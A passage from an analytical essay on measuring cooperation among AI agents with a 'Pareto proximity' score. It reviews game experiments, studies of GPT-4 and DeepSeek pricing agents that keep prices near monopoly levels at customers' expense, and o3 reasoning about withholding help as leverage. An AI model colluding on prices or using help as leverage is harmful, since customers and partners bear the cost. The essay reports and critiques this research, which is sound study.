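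The evidence from Kumar and colleagues has also weakened. In the earlier version of their paper, thinking variants scored 0.029 higher, only about 3% of the distance between the equilibrium and the optimum, and they cited a similar finding by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. In the latest version, which adds six models and controls for general ability, the effect is no longer credible. Several of their models can run with thinking on or off, which makes this a better test than comparing unrelated models.

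### Newer models in repeated games

A model that defects in a single round may still cooperate when it meets the same partner again. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven providers in 38 games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.8% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. The action-based score in this game is 1 minus the cooperation rate, so these models score 0.29, 0.43 and 0.99.

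The study quotes reasoning from all three models, which reach different conclusions. In the quoted examples, GPT-5 Nano identifies defection as the dominant strategy and defects. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates for nine rounds and then defects in the tenth, when its partner can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 keeps cooperating after a betrayal. We would expect the three to behave more alike if reasoning simply made models selfish.

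A model's cooperation also depends heavily on its partner. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 against partners with fixed strategies. Cooperation averaged 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones, which try to gain at the other player's expense. The partner's reputation mattered less. Cooperation averaged 61.9 when the reputation was good and 41.5 when it was bad. The partner's emotions had no significant effect.

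The same models could therefore look highly cooperative or highly selfish depending on their partners. When all the players are copies of one model, as in Kumar and colleagues' games, a model that reciprocates may score near 0 or near 1 depending on how the first round goes.

### From games to scientific reports

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model's score in a game predicts how it will behave in real work by having their models analyse data and write scientific reports. Four teams worked in sequence. The first prepared the data, the second built a statistical model, the third evaluated it and the fourth wrote the report. Each team had two or three agents, all running the same language model. The agents could run code, send messages and ask other teams to do additional work.

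The datasets were synthetic, so the researchers knew what a correct report should contain. In an ecology task, for example, the report should state the number of species and identify a sudden shift in their populations. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each report for accuracy, quality (rigour and presentation) and completeness (having all seven standard sections).

The latest version covers 3,473 conditions, each a combination of model, task, budget and other settings. If the games did predict the results, developers could use them to screen models with less time and computation. Kumar and colleagues estimate that the games are up to 44 times faster and use up to 27 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process).

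### Was the budget really a shared resource problem?

All four teams paid for their tokens from one budget of $0.50 to $10, and the project failed if the money ran out before the report was finished. This was meant to resemble the games, where players share a limited pool.

But the models rarely ran short of money. At the prices that Kumar and colleagues set, a run with the median number of tokens would cost about 15 cents, less than a third of the smallest budget. Only two of the 41 models, both from the Qwen3.6 family, used more than 50 cents per run on average. In the earlier version's analysis, the size of the budget had no credible effect on any of the three grades.

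The agents also had no reason to be selfish. In the common-pool game, a player who takes a token keeps it, but an agent that spends more of the project's money gets no private reward. All the agents were working toward the same report. The task is closer to a coordination game than to a social dilemma, so we shouldn't expect restraint in the common-pool game to matter much here.

### How the games entered the analysis

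Kumar and colleagues predicted the grades from each model's average behaviour in each of the six games, such as its effort in Weakest-Link, rather than from Pareto proximity.

These averages come from a limited number of simulations, so they contain some noise. Noise in a predictor makes its effect look smaller than it is. If half of the variation in measured effort were noise, an ordinary regression would find only half of the true slope. Kumar and colleagues therefore used a measurement-error model with two levels. The first treats a model's observed average as its true tendency *θ* plus random error, whose size they estimated from the spread between simulations. The second predicts the grade from the true tendencies:

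grade = *α* + *βθ* + controls + random error.

Each game has its own *β*, which is the change in the grade when a model's tendency is one standard deviation higher. The controls include the task, the budget, the model's size and its results on standard ability tests.

This correction is sensible but solves a small problem. The largest standard error in the earlier version was 0.35 standard deviations, and even if every model's average had been that noisy, the slope would have shrunk by only about 12%.

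### Which behaviours went with better reports

In the latest version, models that withdrew more in O-Ring wrote less accurate, lower-quality and less complete reports. The effects of other games were positive for some grades and negative for others. The table shows the coefficients from the earlier version, which covered 34 models and 1,462 conditions. Grades run from 0 to 1, and an asterisk marks a credible effect.

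| One standard deviation more of | Is more of it cooperative? | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link effort | Yes | +0.048* | +0.091* | +0.150* |
| O-Ring withdrawal | Up to 6 units | −0.008* | −0.146* | −0.216* |
| Common-pool extraction | No | −0.022 | +0.827* | +0.748* |
| Common-pool extraction with punishment | No | −0.006 | −0.632* | −0.578* |
| Public Goods contribution to the group pool | Yes | −0.041* | +0.321* | +0.001 |
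| Collective Risk contribution | Up to about 1 token per round | 0.000 | +0.012* | −0.004 |

If cooperative models wrote better reports, the coefficients would be positive for behaviour that helps the group and negative for extraction. The Weakest-Link results fit this pattern, but the common-pool results don't, because models that extracted more wrote better and more complete reports. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models which use more resources also produce more output. This is plausible, but it is a reason not to use the game to screen for cooperation.

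O-Ring is the hardest case to interpret. Players withdraw units for what the prompt calls "productive effort", and the optimum is 6 units each. A negative coefficient could therefore mean that models which contributed more to their teams wrote worse reports. The abstract says roughly the opposite, that models which invest in team production do better. The earlier version's introduction refers to models that "withdraw from multiplicative team production", as if withdrawing meant dropping out.

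The result would still make sense if most models withdrew more than 6 units, because withdrawing less would then bring them closer to the optimum. But a single coefficient can't show whether models withdrew too little or too much.

Using raw behaviour instead of Pareto proximity matters in only some of the games. In Weakest-Link, the action-based score is 1 minus a tenth of the average effort, so replacing effort with the score would only reverse the sign of the coefficient. The same replacement would make little difference in Public Goods or the two common-pool games, where the optimum is also at one end of the range. In O-Ring and Collective Risk, the optimum is between the ends, and the score could give a completely different result. One of these two is the only game whose effect has the same sign for all three grades in the latest version, so we can't infer from that effect how well the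 score would have predicted the grades.

### Many reports, few models

The common-pool coefficients are suspiciously large, since a change of 0.827 covers most of the scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because models that extract a lot in one version of the game also do so in the other. When two predictors move together, their effects are hard to separate, and a regression can give them large coefficients with opposite signs. A model one standard deviation higher on both would have an expected quality only 0.195 higher.

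Adding more conditions doesn't solve this problem, because each model's game results are the same in every condition. The 3,473 conditions contain at most 41 different sets of game results. The earlier version used only 34 models to produce estimates for six games and four measures of size, ability and model type.

The equation in that version also has no term for other differences between models. Suppose one model writes good reports because its developer trained it on scientific papers. That model may appear in more than a hundred conditions, and the regression treats each one as new evidence that the model's behaviour in the games explains the good reports. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

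Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that general ability could explain both good play and good reports, and they describe their results as associations rather than effects. Their controls reduce this problem but can't remove it. The number of conditions per model also ranges from 6 for Gemma-4-31B to 179 for a small Granite model, so the results reflect some models more than others.

The grades add further uncertainty. When two experts graded 50 of the reports, GPT-5.4-mini's ratings differed from theirs by an average of 0.7 to 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. A second AI judge agreed fairly well with the first on quality (a correlation of 0.88) but less well on accuracy (0.59). Random errors average out over thousands of reports, but a bias toward long or confident writing would consistently raise the same models' scores.

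### Two more direct tests

The theory-of-mind prompt provides a different kind of evidence, because Kumar and colleagues could switch it on and off for the same model. It lowered Pareto proximity in the games by 0.035, but they found no credible benefit for the accuracy or quality of the reports. Across 1,159 runs that differed only in this prompt, they also found no significant change in how teams passed work to each other. The change in the score was small, so a larger improvement might still help. But these results give developers no reason to expect that a prompt which improves play in the games will also improve teamwork.

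Kumar and colleagues used the score itself as a predictor only once, to test whether models with better scores talk to their teammates differently. They listed 109 cooperative and 98 self-interested terms and counted how often each model used them in team discussions. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant link between a model's score and its use of these terms.

The result closest to statistical significance was for deference to teammates, which was less common in models with worse scores (*p* = 0.053). Talk about conserving resources was more common in those models, the opposite of what one might expect, but this result wasn't significant either.

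This test was too weak to rule out a large effect. Models used about 22 cooperative terms per 1,000 words on average. The estimated difference between a model at the equilibrium and one at the optimum was 19 terms, with an interval from −24 to +62. That interval includes zero as well as differences larger than the average rate.

### Willing but unable

Even a perfect measure of willingness to cooperate wouldn't fully predict teamwork, because agents also need to be competent. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied language models in a task where an agent loses nothing by helping others, and examined the private thoughts that agents wrote before acting. OpenAI's o3 wrote about withholding help or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. o3 and GPT-5-mini began to talk as if they were trading, although the task didn't involve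 a market.

GPT-4.1-mini had almost no such thoughts (0.3%), but its results were poor because it made too many mistakes. It would need to get better at the task, whereas o3 would need a reason to share what it has. A developer who looked only at the results might think the two models had the same problem.

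## Whose interests does the score leave out?

A group's total payoff doesn't show how its members shared it. When A exploits B in the prisoner's dilemma, the pair gets a fairly good payoff-based score of 0.25, although B would have been better off if both had defected. Compared with the equilibrium, A gained 4 points and B lost 1, and the score reflects only the net gain of 3.

The score treats one player's points as worth the same as another's, and it leaves out everyone outside the game. This omission matters most when the players are competing companies, because cooperation between them can raise prices for their customers.

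### Inequality among the players

A researcher can calculate a separate score for each player by putting that player's payoffs into the formula. A's score is (3 − 5) / (3 − 1), or −1, and B's is (3 − 0) / (3 − 1), or 1.5. Their average is 0.25, the same as the group's score, because both players can gain 2 points from cooperation. When the possible gains differ, the group's score is an average that gives more weight to players with more to gain.

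Individual scores can show that some agents did badly even when the group's average is good. With contracts, the six models in the CoopEval benchmark averaged 0.20, but Claude's payoff of 0.846 points in the public goods game gives it a much worse score of 1.31.

The drawback is that ten players have ten scores, which may not clearly rank one group above another. The scores also depend on the period over which the researcher adds up payoffs. If A and B take turns exploiting each other, one of them scores 1.5 in every round, but over an even number of rounds both average 2.5 points and score 0.25.

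Scoring only the worst-off player gives a single number again. The optimum is then the outcome with the highest minimum payoff, which in this game is mutual cooperation. Exploitation scores 1.5. But this method ignores everyone else's payoffs, so two players who get 3 points each would rank above two who get 2.9 and 10.

A compromise is to multiply the players' gains over some baseline, since one very small gain makes the whole product small. With a baseline of 0 points, mutual cooperation gives 3 × 3 = 9, exploitation 5 × 0 = 0 and mutual defection 1 × 1 = 1. With *n* players, it is best to take the *n*th root of the product before converting it to a score, because otherwise the scores of large groups bunch up near 1. In the common-pool game, ten players who take 7 tokens each get 16 points each, compared with 30 at the optimum and 10 at the equilibrium. They score 0.70 with the tenth root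 and 0.998 without it.

The table compares these remedies in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation scores 0 and mutual defection scores 1 on all of them.

| Measure | Score when A exploits B |
|---|---|
| Total payoff | 0.25 |
| A's own payoff | −1.00 |
| B's own payoff | 1.50 |
| Worst-off player's payoff | 1.50 |
| Product of gains, baseline of 0 points | 1.50 |
| Product of gains, baseline of −1 point | 0.78 |

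The last two rows show the main weakness of the product. Exploitation ranks below mutual defection with one baseline and above it with the other, so the researcher needs a good reason for choosing either. B's gain is negative if the baseline is the equilibrium payoffs, which are an obvious choice. Multiplying losses makes no sense, because two losses of 2 points give a product of +4. A researcher who uses this baseline therefore has to rule out any outcome that leaves someone worse off than at the equilibrium.

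All these measures put mutual cooperation at 0, but A's own score is even better under exploitation. A would lose 2 points by moving from exploitation to mutual cooperation, so A has no reason to agree to it. When a group score is above 0, the players could earn more in total, but not necessarily individually.

This kind of conflict may be common. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) models two agents that each decide whether to stay put or explore. It distinguishes "collective" dilemmas, in which the pair as a whole could do better, from "Pareto" dilemmas, in which each agent could do better. When only other stable equilibria count as alternatives, Pareto dilemmas are rare, and in most cases the pair could gain only if one agent lost.

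### Comparing one player's points with another's

Rescaling one player's payoffs doesn't change anyone's incentives, but it can move the social optimum. If we multiply all of A's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 10, the totals become 33 for mutual cooperation, 50 when A exploits B, 5 when B exploits A, and 11 for mutual defection. The social optimum is now for A to exploit B, and a pair that always cooperates scores (50 − 33) / (50 − 11), or 0.44. Any multiplier above 1.5 moves the optimum this way.

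Individual scores don't solve this problem. B gets 0 points at the new optimum and 1 at the equilibrium, so B's score now rises as B does better, when it should fall. Mutual cooperation gives B 3 points and a score of (0 − 3) / (0 − 1), or 3, although B much prefers it to both the optimum and the equilibrium.

Whether the new optimum makes sense depends on where the 10 came from. If A's points are worth $10 each and B's are worth $1, exploitation produces the most money. A could pay B $5 and keep $45, and both would be better off than with the $30 and $3 they get from mutual cooperation. If the game doesn't allow such payments, B is worse off. And if the 10 is only a choice of units, because one developer rates outcomes from 0 to 5 and another from 0 to 50, the new optimum means nothing.

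Some experiments give players unequal returns on purpose. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model plays a public goods game with a partner whose earnings may convert at a different rate. Suppose a player who contributes a token loses 0.5 points, after counting their own share of the return, and the partner gains 0.8. The contribution raises joint earnings only if the contributor's points are worth less than 1.6 times the partner's. Above that ratio, keeping the token is both the selfish choice and the one that maximises the total, so the paper no longer treats the game as a social dilemma.

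Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group ranking, has a systematic way of dealing with this. The idea is to state which comparisons between people are meaningful and then use only measures that don't depend on the others. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, Ilia Shilov and colleagues apply it to traffic. They measure each traveller's gain as the difference between the cost of the trip and the highest cost the traveller would accept before staying at home. They then consider two cases:

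- **Cardinal non-comparability:** each traveller's costs may have their own unit and their own zero point. A researcher can multiply one traveller's costs by 10 and add 3 to another's without changing anything meaningful. Under some mild conditions, the only acceptable measure of welfare is then the product of the gains, possibly with different weights for different travellers.
- **Cardinal unit comparability:** all costs are in the same unit, such as francs, but each traveller may have a different zero point. This allows a whole family of measures, which differ in how much they penalise inequality.

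A measure in the second family adds up *w* × *g*^(1 − *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*) over all travellers, where *g* is a traveller's gain, *w* is their weight, and *ρ* is a number the planner chooses. When *ρ* is 0, the result is the ordinary sum. When *ρ* is 1, the formula becomes a sum of logarithms and ranks outcomes as the product does. As *ρ* grows without limit, only the worst-off traveller matters. In the prisoner's dilemma with a baseline of 0, exploitation scores higher than mutual defection if *ρ* is below about 0.57, and lower if *ρ* is above that.

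Payoff-based Pareto proximity normally uses the sum of payoffs, so all payoffs must at least be in the same unit. The version based on the product doesn't require this, because if we multiply A's payoffs and baseline by 10, every product is also multiplied by 10, and this factor cancels in the score. In the example above, mutual cooperation remains the optimum and exploitation still scores 1.5.

The choice can reverse a practical decision. Shilov and colleagues give an example with two travellers, one who cares more about time and one who cares more about money. They use the price of anarchy, for which 1 is the best possible value, to compare charging a toll of 4 on the congested road with charging no toll.

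| Measure of welfare | No toll | Toll of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Product of gains | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Worst-off traveller's gain | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The sum favours no toll and the product favours the toll, while the worst-off traveller's gain gives no reason to prefer either.

Their larger case is a simplified road network of Zurich with 525 road segments and 14,178 trips by business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers. Business travellers care most about time and leisure travellers most about money. With all three measures, inefficiency tends to rise at first as the toll increases and then fall, but it peaks at different tolls. With the sum, the worst toll is 0.00016 francs per kilometre, and raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 improves efficiency substantially. With the worst-off group's gain, the worst toll is 0.00022, and no toll in the range they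 tested is better than having none. (The tolls are probably per metre, since a sixtieth of a centime per kilometre would hardly change anyone's route.)

In the paper's formulas, tolls are a cost to travellers but not income for anyone. The city presumably spends the money on something, so a resident who never drives might gain from a toll that looks inefficient on all three measures. A better way of combining the travellers' gains would still leave out other people's gains.

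### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Economists who study price-fixing use almost the same formula as Pareto proximity, but for the opposite purpose. Their collusion index is

(profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

Nash profit is what the firms earn at the equilibrium of a single round of competition, and monopoly profit is the most they could earn together. If we subtract the index from 1, the Nash profit cancels in the numerator and leaves

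(monopoly profit − profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

This is payoff-based Pareto proximity with the firms as the only players. Perfect price-fixing has a collusion index of 1 and a Pareto proximity of 0.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, call the index the "average profit gain". Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, call it the "collusion index" and also calculate a profit gain for each firm. They write that the index is by definition the average of the firms' gains, which is true in their market because both firms have the same amount at stake. In general, the index is a weighted average of those gains.

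Experimental economists had already used a similar formula for human sellers. EconPort, a teaching site on experimental economics, describes an "index of monopoly effectiveness" for markets with a single seller. The index was about 0.6 when buyers could also make offers, and 1 when the seller posted a price. Its lower reference point is the competitive profit, not the Nash profit. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, perfectly competitive firms would sell at cost and earn nothing, while firms at the Nash equilibrium earn about two-thirds of the monopoly profit, so the index would be 0.66 even without collusion.

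In this market, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and customers can buy either or neither. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) uses the same market and gives profits of 44.6 at the Nash price of 1.47 and 67.5 at the monopoly price of 1.93. The captions describe these as profits per agent, but the demand formula shows that they are totals for both firms. If the firms together earned 60, the collusion index would be (60 − 44.6) / (67.5 − 44.6), or 0.67, and Pareto proximity would be 0.33. In the earlier games this would count as good teamwork, but here the extra profit comes from customers, who pay higher prices.

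Calvano and colleagues tested simple algorithms that learn by trial and error which prices earn the most. The algorithms couldn't communicate and weren't told to collude. The study's index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 depending on the learning settings, which is a Pareto proximity of 0.10 to 0.30. The algorithms kept prices high by punishing price cuts. After a cut, both firms charged less for a while and then gradually returned to the old price. When the researchers gave future profits much less weight, the index fell to 0.16.

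Calvano and colleagues point out that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because an algorithm can also overcharge when it has failed to learn the best price. The index is the same whether high prices come from collusion or from failed learning. To tell the two apart, the researchers checked whether each algorithm's strategy was the best response to the other's. Both strategies were best responses in about half of the sessions they examined most closely, and in the rest the loss from imperfect play was usually tiny.

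These algorithms usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, and each had adapted to one particular rival. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained similar pairs to an index of 0.70 to 0.87 and then swapped their partners. Collusion disappeared and the firms earned roughly the Nash profit, even though the market was the same. The Pareto proximity score would worsen from about 0.2 to 1.

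### Pricing by language models

Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024; details from the August 2026 version) gave each of two firms a pricing agent based on GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, an agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The prompt's instruction was to maximise long-run profit. It didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer program.

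The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to explore and reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Prices and profits were above the Nash level with both prompts, but higher with the first, which brought profits close to the monopoly level. In some runs, prices exceeded the monopoly price. The results were similar when the researchers added noise, made the firms unequal or used the newer GPT-5.2.

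The agents' notes suggest that they didn't undercut each other because they wanted to avoid a price war. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in completed runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. It set substantially higher prices than before. The agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut with a cut of their own, so a fear of price wars was not unreasonable.

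The same mechanism lets selfish players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Kumar and colleagues propose using games as a quick test of what they call "cooperative fitness" before developers deploy a group of agents. If a model's restraint in such games carried over to markets, the model with the best score would also be the one most likely to overcharge customers when setting prices for competing firms.

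### Can regulators reduce the collusion?

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three remedies:

- **A warning:** the prompt states that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and may impose penalties.
- **Expected damages:** the experiment subtracts a penalty from a firm's profit if prices stay well above the Nash level. The penalty grows with the amount the firm has overcharged. The agents see only the reduced profit and don't know about the rule.
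- **A third seller:** a new firm joins the market and sets random prices close to the old Nash price.

Garra's collusion index uses prices instead of profits, so subtracting it from 1 gives action-based Pareto proximity. The table shows the averages of seven runs for each prompt.

| Remedy | Index, first prompt | Pareto proximity, first prompt | Index, second prompt | Pareto proximity, second prompt |
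|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.43 | −0.17 | 1.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 1.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | 0.92 | −0.09 | 1.09 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | 1.37 | −0.57 | 1.57 |

With the first prompt, every remedy that helped customers made Pareto proximity worse. A regulator would want the score to be at least 1.

Using prices also makes the collusion look milder than using profits would. With the first prompt and no remedy, the average price was 1.73, which gives a price-based index of 0.57. If both firms charged exactly that price, the index based on their profits would be 0.78, because profits rise quickly just above the Nash price and level off near the monopoly price.

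Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but comparing it with the other remedies is not quite fair. As Garra acknowledges, a market with more sellers is more competitive even without collusion. The new seller also lowers both reference prices and brings them closer together, to 1.39 and 1.56, so a small price difference changes the index much more than before. Expected damages did not change the market and still brought prices close to the Nash level. However, Garra tested only one model, and the reported significance tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, not the remedies with each other.

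A larger experiment also found that warnings are less effective than penalties. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models decide how much of several products to sell. Firms in this setting can collude by dividing the products between them. In 90 simulations under each set of rules, a written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement. When a separate program looked for signs of coordination and imposed published penalties, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

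Lu and colleagues changed the agents instead of the rules. They trained one version of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff and another to also give weight to the moral principle of choosing what would be best if everyone did the same. With the prompt that led to high prices, ordinary GPT-4o charged the most, the selfish version less and the moral version least. With the more competitive prompt, the moral version charged less than the Nash price.

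This result is odd because a firm that applies the principle only to itself and its competitor should charge the monopoly price, which earns both firms the most if both charge it. The moral agents moved in the opposite direction. Perhaps their training gave them a broader idea of fairness that included customers, or perhaps it just made them respond differently to the prompts. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only three runs for each combination of agents and prompt. Whatever the reason, the agents with moral training would have the worst Pareto proximity scores.

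### Could customers count as players?

A defender of the score could reply that the mistake is leaving customers off the list of players. Customers gain and lose too, so the total should include their payoffs.

A customer's surplus is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. When both firms charge a price *p*, the standard formula for this type of demand gives customers a total surplus of 25 × ln(1 + 2*e*^(8 − 4*p*)). The table shows our calculations for four prices.

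| Outcome | Price | Firms' profit | Customers' surplus | Total | Pareto proximity, firms only | Pareto proximity, with customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms sell at cost | 1.00 | 0 | 117.6 | 117.6 | 2.95 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Combined profit of 60 | 1.69 | 60.0 | 52.1 | 112.1 | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| Monopoly | 1.93 | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 | 0 | 11.9 |

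Including customers moves the optimum from the monopoly price down to the cost of production. The Nash equilibrium doesn't move, because the firms still care only about their own profits, but it is now above the optimum instead of below it. Raising the price above the Nash level therefore improves the score when only the firms count and worsens it when customers count too.

The scores of 3.7 and 11.9 exaggerate the harm, however, because the Nash equilibrium and the new optimum are only 1.5 points apart. The gap is small because 94% of potential customers still buy at the Nash price, and 99% would buy at cost. The actual gains and losses are easier to interpret. When the firms raise their combined profit from 44.6 to 60, they gain 15.4 and their customers lose 19.4.

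The small gap also shows that adding customers to the total doesn't settle how much their interests should count. Raising the price from cost to the Nash level transfers about 45 points from customers to firms, but the total barely changes. Someone who thinks customers need the money more than shareholders do would object to this transfer and would have to give customers more weight in the total. If only the customers counted, the best price would be as low as possible, even if it bankrupted the firms. So the problems of inequality and comparison remain even when customers are included.

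The list could be longer, since firms also have employees and suppliers, and their products may cause pollution. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* includes scenarios in which contributing to the public good helps the partner but harms the environment. A model should contribute if it cares about its partner and hold back if it cares about the environment, but Pareto proximity based on the two players' earnings would reward only contributing.

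Game theory can't determine whose interests the score should count, because the equilibrium depends only on those who make decisions. In an experiment, whoever writes the payoff table decides. For price-fixing, competition law has largely settled the question by protecting customers from agreements that benefit the firms. New uses of AI agents often have no such rule. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention the boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation as an open problem in preventing collusion among AI agents.

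Researchers can report their results honestly without solving that problem. They can limit the score to the agents in the game, state whose payoffs it includes, and report the effect on everyone else separately, in its own units. For the two firms above, they would report a Pareto proximity of 0.33 and a loss to customers of 19.4.

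## Can it be used where the game cannot be solved?

A researcher could calculate both anchors from the rules of all the games so far, but real tasks rarely have such rules. Kumar and colleagues had no payoff table for their teams' scientific reports, so they couldn't have calculated Pareto proximity. A company whose agents negotiate with suppliers might have a simulator that shows what each side earned in a given run, but no formula for the payoffs.

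Even when a game's rules are known, it can have too many strategies to list. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) studies a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items. Each player values the whole pool at 10 points but doesn't know what each item is worth to the other, and both get nothing if they never agree. With ten rounds, each player can face on the order of 100 billion situations that the player can tell apart, and a strategy must specify a response to every one.

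The best joint plan can also be too hard to find. If ten agents each have 11 options, as in Weakest-Link, there are about 26 billion combinations in a single round. The best one is obvious from the rules of Weakest-Link, but it wouldn't be if we had only a simulator of the game.

Sometimes only one anchor is hard to find. In the negotiation game, there is no simple way to find the equilibrium, but a researcher who sees both players' values can easily calculate the highest total by giving each item to the player who values it more. Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls, which are worth 4, 3 and 0 points each to one player and 1, 0 and 3 to the other. The first should get the book and the hats (10 points) and the second the balls (9 points), for a total of 19. This total is an upper limit, since the players can't see each other's values and may be unable to reach it.

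### Why the equilibrium is harder to estimate

Simulated payoffs usually vary from run to run, so a researcher has to estimate them by averaging over runs. Good estimates of the payoffs give a good estimate of the optimum. If each of ten players' estimated payoffs is off by at most 0.5 points for every combination of actions, the estimate of the highest total is off by at most 5 points. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind for the best and worst possible welfare in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*.

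Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* that the worst equilibrium has no such guarantee, because a small error can create or remove an equilibrium.

| | B takes a risk | B plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes a risk** | 10, 10 | 1.9, 5 |
| **A plays safe** | 5, 1.9 | 2, 2 |

When both players play safe, they are in equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 2 to 1.9. If the researcher estimates the 1.9 as 2.1, switching seems to pay, and the only equilibrium left is for both to take the risk. This error of 0.2 moves the worst equilibrium total from 4 to 20, which is also the optimum, so both ends of the scale are the same.

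A partial remedy is to search for approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within *ε* of the truth, then in the estimated game no player can gain more than 2*ε* by leaving a true equilibrium. With an error of 0.2, the search would therefore allow gains of up to 0.4. The apparent gain from leaving the safe outcome is only 0.1, so the search would find that outcome. But it would also accept outcomes that aren't equilibria, some of which may be far worse for the group than any true equilibrium.

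More computing power doesn't fully solve the problem either, because finding a mixed equilibrium is "PPAD-complete", and no known method for such problems is always fast.

### Training or prompting agents to act as anchors

A researcher can avoid solving the game by training some agents to be selfish and others to maximise the group's total reward, then using their results as the two ends of the scale. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained both kinds in three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. Their own aim was to measure how much reward agents must share before cooperating is in their own interest. Each agent keeps a fraction of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. An agent that keeps everything is selfish. If each of *n* agents keeps 1/*n*, they all receive the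 same amount, so each does best by raising the total.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow only while at least one is left in the patch. Selfish agents stripped the patches bare. Agents that kept 29% of their reward and shared the rest picked an average of 540 apples between them, and sharing more brought no improvement. A single agent trained alone collected more than that, so the seven would have done better if six of them had stayed out of the way. Using 540 as the social optimum would therefore make a group that beat the selfish agents look closer to the best possible result than it was.

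The selfish anchor can be wrong as well. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points split among all five agents. Selfish agents that trained together from the start ate red ones almost exclusively. But eating a mushroom makes more of its colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later, when the others eat the new ones. Selfish agents learned this when the researchers trained them alone first and then added players one at a time.

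The agents that ate red mushrooms were therefore not at a true equilibrium, since each could have gained by switching. If their result were the upper anchor, a later group could get credit for cooperating when it had only become better at acting selfishly.

One way to check whether the anchor is an equilibrium is to hold all but one of the agents fixed and look for a strategy that earns the remaining agent more. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tries all 59,049 possible sequences of ten contributions. In a game too large for that, a researcher would have to train an agent to find a better strategy. If the trained agent earns more, the anchor isn't an equilibrium. If it doesn't, the anchor still may not be one, because the agent may have been trained badly.

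Prompting takes less compute than training, but the result depends on which actions the model treats as cooperative. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language models with altruistic prompts sometimes harvested too little and starved, and smaller models often survived longer with selfish prompts. The Collective strategies in Willis and colleagues' study of hundreds of agents similarly cooperated too much in the threshold game. Prompting for the highest total is a better starting point than prompting for altruism, but it still gives only the best total found so far.

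### Solving a smaller game

Another approach is to treat whole agents as moves. Tewolde and colleagues, for instance, analyse a game in which each player only picks a language model to play for them. *α-Rank* (2019) calls this kind of game a "meta-game" and its moves "styles of play". The approach belongs to empirical game theory, which models a game from simulations. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald write in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) that researchers developed empirical game theory for situations too complex to specify and solve by hand.

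Li and Wellman used it to compare 17 ways of producing a negotiator. Three were simple rules, such as never accepting an offer, and the rest involved learning. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train each method ten times from different random starting points.
2. Let every resulting agent negotiate 20,000 times with every other, and record the average payoffs.
3. For each method, draw ten of its agents at random, allowing repeats, and average their results. This gives a payoff table with 17 rows and 17 columns.
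4. Solve the table for an equilibrium. If there are several, choose the one that spreads its probability most evenly over the methods.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a million times to see how much the results depend on lucky training runs.

Against equilibrium opponents in the ten-round game, a player would lose 0.002 points (± 0.020) by using the strongest method and 1.8 points by never accepting an offer.

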